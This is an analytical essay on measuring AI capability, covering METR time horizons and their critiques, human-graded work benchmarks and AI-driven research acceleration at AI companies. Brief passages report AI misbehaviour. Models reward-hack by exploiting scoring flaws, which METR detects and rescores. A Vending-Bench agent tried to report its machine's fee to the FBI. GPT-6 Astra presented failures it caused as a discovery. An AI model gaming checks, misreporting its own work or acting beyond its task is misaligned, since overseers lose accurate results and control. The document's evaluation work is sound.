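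By May 2026 the suite was close to its limit. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still carried that notice in August. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer tasks and a doubling time of 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are more open-ended, and the longest would take people far longer than anything in the original suite.

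Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, doubling every 131 days by about 7, and doubling every 3.6 months by about 10. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, a month of full-time work, as a milestone. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about April 2028 if it doubled every seven months, and about a year earlier if it doubled every 3.6 months.

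Even forecasters who know the data well have underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. By March, she thought the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

One reason for the growth may be that newer models are less likely to keep repeating an action that does not work. Kwa and colleagues classified transcripts of 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's reasoning model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in 2. That fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models are less likely to let one error lead to another. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with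 8 for GPT-4. The two sets are not directly comparable because o1's failures were on harder tasks.

### How far to trust the hours

The growth rate of time horizons is much more certain than the horizon of any single model. Most of the criticisms concern the figures for how long tasks take people, the small number of long tasks, or the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

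Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 suite had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite had no valid measured time, usually because too few people had succeeded. In March, METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and that 80% of its estimates fell within a factor of four. When many lengths are uncertain, the tasks that appear longest tend to be those METR has overestimated, so the strongest models' horizons tend to be too high. METR's rough correction for this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. For leading models generally, METR suggests a reduction of about 30% but cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

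A different problem with the human times could make the horizons too low. METR uses only the times of people who completed a task successfully. In the original study's HCAST and machine-learning tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and the people who failed might well have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, finds that accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. This increase is about as large as METR's correction for noise, so it is unclear whether the published hours are too high overall.

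ErnestScribbler also asked what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another. The horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 up or down, which would put Claude Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not affect how fast they grow. At a doubling every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, so the error matters a lot for deciding which tasks to delegate today but little for forecasting 2030.

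If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the chart would also understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more of METR's data.

The shortage of long tasks is a separate source of error, and METR considers the choice of tasks the most important uncertainty. METR often allows for an error of a factor of two in either direction. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is even wider because the model solved most of the tasks in the suite, leaving few failures to show where its limit lies. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and 4 reliably.

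A handful of results can therefore move the estimate by hours. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR removed the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other models' horizons generally changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the fall came from machine-learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 had done unusually well. Training on the public tasks would produce that pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concluded that the successes were probably genuine and that the drop showed how noisy the measure had become. Also correcting for noise in the human times lowers the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, just inside the published interval.

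A system may also succeed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. METR uses keyword searches and language models to find suspicious runs. Several people then review these runs and rescore any in which the system cheated. In January, METR also changed or removed some tasks that were too easy to exploit. These checks are essential on long tasks, where a few false successes could have the same effect as the machine-learning results did for Claude Opus 4.6.

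The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% ones. METR tried fitting several other curves and found that they could raise recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, argues that the published 80% figures are about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. A system can complete four out of five randomly drawn tasks only if the tasks are short enough for it to manage many of the hard ones as well as the typical ones. Analysts thus disagree even about whether the published figures are too high or too low. The critique adds that its correction would shift forecasts by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend line without changing the slope much.

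Nguyen and Fithian examined the assumption behind METR's curve that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with the time people took. In general, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A system that could do tasks at the short end of this range could usually do those at the long end. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

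This weakens the claim that AI has improved at a constant exponential rate, since the time scale has the same fault that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* finds in Epoch AI's index. It doesn't weaken the evidence that AI has improved, because Nguyen and Fithian's scores for general ability on the tasks, which don't refer directly to hours, produced almost the same line as METR's horizons. The chart may thus be a good record of growing ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nobody yet knows whether there are other flat stretches among tasks that take people weeks.

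Measuring how long people take on such tasks would be expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than METR used for its entire original study, and some of those people would fail. Future measurements of long horizons will probably rely on estimates even more than current ones do.

### Horizons outside software

A system's time horizon depends on the kind of task, so a model has no single overall value. METR compared horizons in several other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different absolute lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A system with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about 7 minutes in a field two orders of magnitude behind. Even if the horizon in that field also doubled every 131 days, it would take about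 two years and five months to reach 12 hours.

That comparison matters more for the dispute about general AI than the headline figure does. Similar growth rates across fields suggest that rapid progress isn't limited to software. The large differences in the length of task AI can complete suggest that a system can be very good at long programming tasks and poor at work that people finish in minutes.

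The evidence from other tests is less solid than the evidence from METR's own. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, and found a doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suspected that much of the difference came from the human times, which were estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need and appeared too low for the easiest problems. Underestimating the times for the easiest problems shortens the horizons of weak models, which makes later growth look faster. A comment on Transformer, an AI news site, objects that many benchmarks in cross-field comparisons also rely on guessed times, and that developers train their models heavily for all of them. If so, similar trends across these benchmarks are weaker confirmation than they appear,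 because the same errors could affect each one.

The method may not work at all in some fields, because it requires longer tasks to be harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which they often were not. Kwa and Cheng (2025), of METR, found only a weak relation between human time and AI success in questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If a system succeeds on about half of all tasks whether they take five minutes or five hours, its success curve is nearly flat, and a tiny change in the results could move the point where it crosses 50% from minutes to days. Such a system might be very useful, but knowing that it had "a horizon of three hours" would hardly help an employer decide which work to give it.

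This seriously limits claims about jobs in general. Software tasks may suit the method because longer ones tend to contain more steps that depend on one another. A person might need an hour to watch a film and answer a question about it, but if the answer is in one scene, a longer film need not make the question harder for a machine.

### What a week-long horizon would mean

METR's results support the claim that LLM-style systems have gone from completing software tasks that take a skilled person a few seconds to completing many that take a full working day. The steps of these tasks depend on one another. In debugging a complicated program, for example, each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This progress is therefore good evidence against the view that accumulating errors will keep token-by-token systems from finishing long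 tasks.

A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would probably finish a 40-hour task sooner than a person would, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its chance of success would not be 50% on every such task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the 40-hour model behaved the same way, a manager would have to check all its work unless they knew which tasks it could do. With that knowledge, they would get far more out of it than the 50% figure suggests.

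The 40 hours would also be a newcomer's time, because METR's professionals get the same instructions as the AI and have no previous knowledge of the project. In one small experiment, Kwa and colleagues used real changes to METR's own software and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI systems succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours might take an experienced insider between about 2 and 8. To replace a week of an experienced employee's time, a company would therefore need a system with a horizon much longer than a week, or one that had acquired the employee's knowledge. Patel's complaint that LLMs do not learn on the job applies to the second option.

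METR's tasks also differ from much office work in having clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 forms of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that AI did worse on the messier tasks of a given length. But performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate and showed no sign of a plateau. Even the messier tasks could be scored by software, however, and METR later found that AI's results dropped substantially when people judged the whole product instead of running automatic checks. In its November update, METR also found that models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to figures from inside OpenAI and Google that imply far shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's chart.

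Long horizons could be more useful than they seem because, as Cotra observes, work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Ten people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. But in a month-long software project, one person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the stock-control system. If every long project is made up of shorter tasks, a system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Agents have already produced a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months, though its specification was unusually exact.

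Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project rely on a shared understanding that their written plans leave out. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers without that understanding could complete might itself be a two-month task. Her colleague Tom has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need, which would distinguish work that can be split among many people from work whose steps must be done in order. By that measure, many month-long software projects would count as much shorter tasks, while a mathematician's year on a single conjecture might still count as a year.

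## Professional work graded by people

The success of most professional work depends on someone's judgement. A client accepts a design or sends it back, and an editor decides whether to publish an article. METR's automatic scoring captures little of this, so other researchers have asked people to grade whole pieces of work. In these studies, the models' results range from nearly matching experts to producing no acceptable work.

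### Freelance projects and office documents

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in 23 kinds of work including animation, architecture and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's finished work. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its version as at least equally good.

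In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Audio editing was one of the few kinds of project that the 2025 agents could do. For instance, they could separate the vocals from the backing in a recording, a short request that good software can already handle. They usually failed at architectural design. An agent might deliver several views of a house in which the house changed from one image to the next. Mazeika and colleagues found that 45.6% of the failures were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with some overlap. An agent can check for a missing file much more easily than it can improve a poor design, so part of the later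 rise may come from agents finishing their work more carefully.

AI did much better on office documents at about the same time. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI's version with an expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, slightly below parity, since two equally good experts would each win or tie at least half. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

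In both tests, graders judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the difference between 2.5% and 47.6% probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects end in videos, drawings or 3D models. GDPval also gives the whole request in one message, whereas a lawyer has to meet the client, work out which document the case needs and revise it after comments. A score of 70% therefore does not mean that AI can do 70% of a lawyer's job.

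### Research work and the judgement it needs

Epoch AI graded models by the standard it applies to its own staff. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's regular work, such as designing a graphic, drafting a short research report and building an interactive data tool (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and made one attempt without help.

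Epoch's researchers then graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

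One reason was that the models reused existing ideas. Text prediction may encourage this, because the most likely research proposal resembles many earlier ones. In the October round, models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The models also relied too much on their first attempts, whereas a designer will usually look at a chart, dislike something and redraw it. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which may explain why they revised so little.

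The third weakness was picking out key findings. While running a pilot experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graphic too crowded to communicate much, while a staff designer made a simple chart from the same request.

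A model that could do a fifth of such work would still fail all of 11 randomly chosen tasks about 9% of the time, so the result of zero acceptable tasks doesn't prove that models can do none of it. Hong and colleagues had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the researchers drop tasks as models master them, the remaining tasks will always seem too hard for models. The models also got no comments on a draft, as a new employee would.

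METR tested judgement more directly in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reported that the researchers considered none of them useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both assessments can be right if a design can be competent without being worth running.

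In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is a good test of whether a model can recognise quality without a checker, because an argument can be fluent and well organised and still rest on a premise that nobody should accept. The results are hard to interpret, though, because people also disagree about philosophy, and a model's score may sometimes be defensible even when it differs from the human scores. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

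### Running a simulated business

Human grading is slow and expensive, so some researchers instead score agents by how much money they make running a simulated business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had LLM agents run a virtual vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and collecting cash. Each step is simple, so the test isolates the ability to stay coherent over a long time, which OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had suggested was what AI co-workers were missing.

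Each agent began with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who played, but its results varied widely between runs. In bad runs, agents assumed that a delivery had arrived when it had not, and some never recovered. One agent decided that the machine's daily fee was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

*AutoVend* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2, a later version that extends the task to a simulated year, and newer tests with a whole supermarket or several online stores that share a warehouse. Claude Opus 4.5 ended the simulated year with about $5,000 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 three months later. These tests are harder than a single sale because a purchasing decision affects stock and cash long afterwards. But, as *AutoVend* points out, it is hard to tell from the final balance why an agent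 did well or badly.

ORGWorld, a test from late 2026, simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent's duties change and it has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

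### Why graded work and time horizons diverge

The same model can look nearly ready to replace an employee on one test and far from ready on another. The table shows Claude Fable 5.2's results, including one from GDPx, a set of 206 specialist tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and materials science. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, and they criticise GDPval for choosing fields by share of GDP.

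| Test | Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ORGWorld | Simulated workdays completed | 69.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% |
| GDPx | Score on difficult specialist tasks | 16.4% |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Tasks that met the employee standard | None |

METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that Understanding AI describes as "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". A programmer who has to make a program run 30 times faster knows when the job is done, but a researcher who has to design an informative experiment must first decide what would be informative. Results from games show that the number of decisions is not the main obstacle. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a card game that requires long stretches of unaided play but clearly defines winning.

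The gap widens when instructions leave out context. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to less than half their length, omitting details such as where to find the data and what format to use. Real requests are often closer to the short version, because colleagues already know the missing details. An Epoch designer, for example, remembers which charts confused readers last year, but a written style guide may not mention them. The outside contractors in METR's small experiment were slow, which also suggests that such knowledge matters a great deal.

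Graders also notice faults that nobody wrote a check for, and one serious fault can sink an otherwise good piece. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each of them independently with probability q. It produces an acceptable piece with probability

q²⁰

If a model has an 82% chance of meeting each requirement, about Fable 5.2's average in Epoch's trial, its chance of meeting all of them is roughly 2%. At 95% per requirement, that chance is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Real requirements are not independent, and some are much harder than others, but the formula shows how a model can meet most requirements yet almost never finish a task, and how the share of acceptable work can stay near zero for years and then rise steeply.

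The same work can be judged differently under different grading standards. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models met the standard Epoch expects of a contractor but not of an employee. In GDPx, partly correct work on legal and financial tasks normally earns no credit. The ranking of models changed when Kan and colleagues allowed partial credit on those tasks and excluded three fields in which safety filters sometimes block answers.

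The quality of the work also depends on the brief. The writer Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers, and judged the resulting video to be at human-expert level. That request let the model choose something it was good at, whereas Epoch needed a particular chart. Even so, Mollick (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026) calls the model only "almost" general AI, because it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that simple errors are no longer the main problem, which makes the remaining gaps harder to describe.

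### How much of the gap rapid progress answers

These scores are also rising fast. On the Remote Labor Index, the agents' success rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year, a 27-fold increase in the ratio of successes to failures. If that ratio kept growing at the same rate, agents would succeed on 90% of the projects by about August 2027. With only two data points, that projection is uncertain, and the last projects may be the hardest. Still, the increase so far is strong evidence against the idea that AI improves only at work a program can check.

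Other tests gave similar results. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to use AI for his own tasks in February 2026, it failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. The leading score in Epoch's later trials rose by 17 points between October and November. On GDPx, the best score rose from 12% on 1 November to 19.3% less than four weeks later.

Progress is uneven, however. GPT-6.2 Astra set the new record on GDPx but met no more of Epoch's requirements than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the earlier model, also reports uneven gains. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, up from its predecessor's 22.4%, but its score on OpenAI's internal design tasks was 50.0%, up only slightly from 47.4%.

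Rising scores are therefore evidence against much of the argument about quality, but less of the argument about hidden context, because the freelance projects and GDPval tasks come with written briefs and most of the necessary files. A model could reach 90% on both and still need someone to explain what the organisation wants. OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite, which fits the hidden-context explanation.

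Limited reliability also makes models at the current scores less useful to an employer. With 41.3% of projects acceptable, a client who commissions ten would expect to keep about four, but has to inspect all ten to find them. Inspecting a logo takes a minute, but inspecting a market analysis carefully may take nearly as long as doing the work, so the client saves little time until they can trust most of the results.

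## Records of AI use inside AI companies

AI companies are well placed to judge what their agents achieve, because the people who set the tasks know the context and see how the results are used. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released internal figures in the autumn of 2026. At OpenAI, agents working alone failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them. Yet METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

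### An early and unusual case

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that staff at an AI company can use a model before the public does, and sometimes use models that the company never releases. They also use models far more than other employers would pay for. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is $600,000 over 250 working days. The median was a little over $600 a day in mid-August, so usage roughly quadrupled in two months, which is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

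*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) compares use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside and outside the company. Use was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven outside it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few OpenAI researchers were comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. By October, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

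AI companies also employ experts in the technology, and much of their work is code and experiments with measurable results, which suits models trained on verifiable tasks. A hospital that bought the same models would probably get less from them at first. But AI research is harder than most office work, so an agent that fails at a research task might still manage a clerical one.

### What OpenAI measured

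OpenAI published two reports on its own research in 2026, in September and November. In the September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded in sessions where researchers asked them for help. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

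This method covers work that people actually wanted done. But it can only score tasks that leave clear evidence of success or failure, so it probably misses much of the work that depends on taste and judgement.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) tracked how often agents succeeded without human intervention between March and October. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% to 46%, as The Rundown AI reported. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In the September data, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so excluding these cases makes a large difference to the rate.

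The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after its training. Inference code is easier to verify than most work, since developers can test whether it runs correctly and how fast. So although automatic checks make it easier to train a model for a task, some tasks that can be checked this way are still hard for agents.

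Agents contribute least to deciding what to do. In the September report, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the text agents produced. In November, OpenAI researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

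Some of the rise in success may come from researchers delegating more of the tasks that agents already do well. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and never improve. If researchers raise the first kind from 20% to 40% of what they delegate, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%. But OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work over time, which would hide some of the models' improvement. The company could separate the two effects by running its old and new models on the same sample of tasks.

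### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, Naam used these records to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overestimate how long a task AI can do in practice. He converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with horizons from company data. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's figure for Gemini 4 Argon. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

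Naam also gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If he used the same internal figures for his other ratios, the benchmarks implied a horizon of a little over six hours for each company's own model.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, so two success rates are enough to fix it. Placing 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, gives these results:

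| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The calculation also supports his claim that reliable performance improved slowly, since the 80% horizon hardly changed while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The calculation is a rough check, because a curve through two points always fits them exactly and 16 minutes is far below the range of the data. The Google figure depends on Naam's reading of the company's data.

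Naam's figure for OpenAI therefore looks about right, but the benchmark side of his comparison is less certain. He notes that the Epoch index may not be the best starting point. In the spring, METR's tests stopped giving reliable horizons above 16 hours, so converting the strongest models' index scores into horizons requires extrapolating beyond the data that link the two scales. The 80% horizons are doubtful even for older models. One statistical critique of METR's chart argued that they were about ten times too high. If that is correct, the gap with OpenAI shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold.

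Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. This could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's records with the best models from any company. It does little to explain the 33-fold gap, for which Naam matched each company's records to the score of its own model.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that cannot work or that needs a password it doesn't have. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, removing them would roughly double OpenAI's 80% horizon, to a little over half an hour, but would still leave a gap of more than tenfold.

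Different ways of estimating human time may account for much of the rest of the gap. METR measures how long skilled newcomers take, and in its small experiment they were many times slower than insiders. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, a task that METR would count as three hours might count as half an hour at OpenAI. Having both kinds of worker do the same sample of OpenAI's tasks would show how much of the gap is real, but nobody has done this yet.

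Even so, Naam's practical point holds. An employer who hears that AI has a horizon of many hours should not expect to give it many hours of the company's own work and get a usable result four times out of five.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that improvement was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time assessors worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

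The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Most of the team, though not all, settled on "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

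METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

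Outsiders cannot check METR's central judgement that AI caused the acceleration, so they have to rely on METR's reputation. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers go faster, is plausible, but Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

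The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation that doesn't depend on the hidden evidence. Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. If AI agents had caused a further doubling on top of the one from reasoning, the industry's best models should now be improving at four times the original pace. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once.

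This is the most serious challenge to METR's conclusion. METR agrees that other factors mattered a great deal at the start, but disagrees about why the faster pace has lasted. METR could be right if the gains from reasoning training have faded and help from AI has replaced them, but its reasons for believing this are redacted.

A smaller change of pace can also fit the scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the data quite well. Scores for unreleased models are evidence against a jump with no change in slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI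 to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. In August, the company said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using the private version of that document, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

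### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation starts from "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress has to come from better algorithms.

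Let m be the overall speed-up and s the share of past progress that came from algorithms, or software. The software then has to improve faster by a factor of

r = 1 + (m − 1)/s

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires software to improve three times as fast if it supplied half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra thinks a factor of 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's estimate.

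Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relation, a standard economic formula in which output depends on each input raised to a fixed power. If the power for labour is a, and the computation available for experiments stays on its old path, labour has to increase by a factor of r^(1/a). If labour and computation are equally important, a is one half and the factor is r², so the range of 2 to 3 for software becomes 4 to 9 for labour.

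These results depend heavily on the inputs:

| Overall speed-up from AI | Software's share of past progress | Weight of labour | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Half | 1/2 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.72 | Half | 1/2 | 2.4 | 6 |
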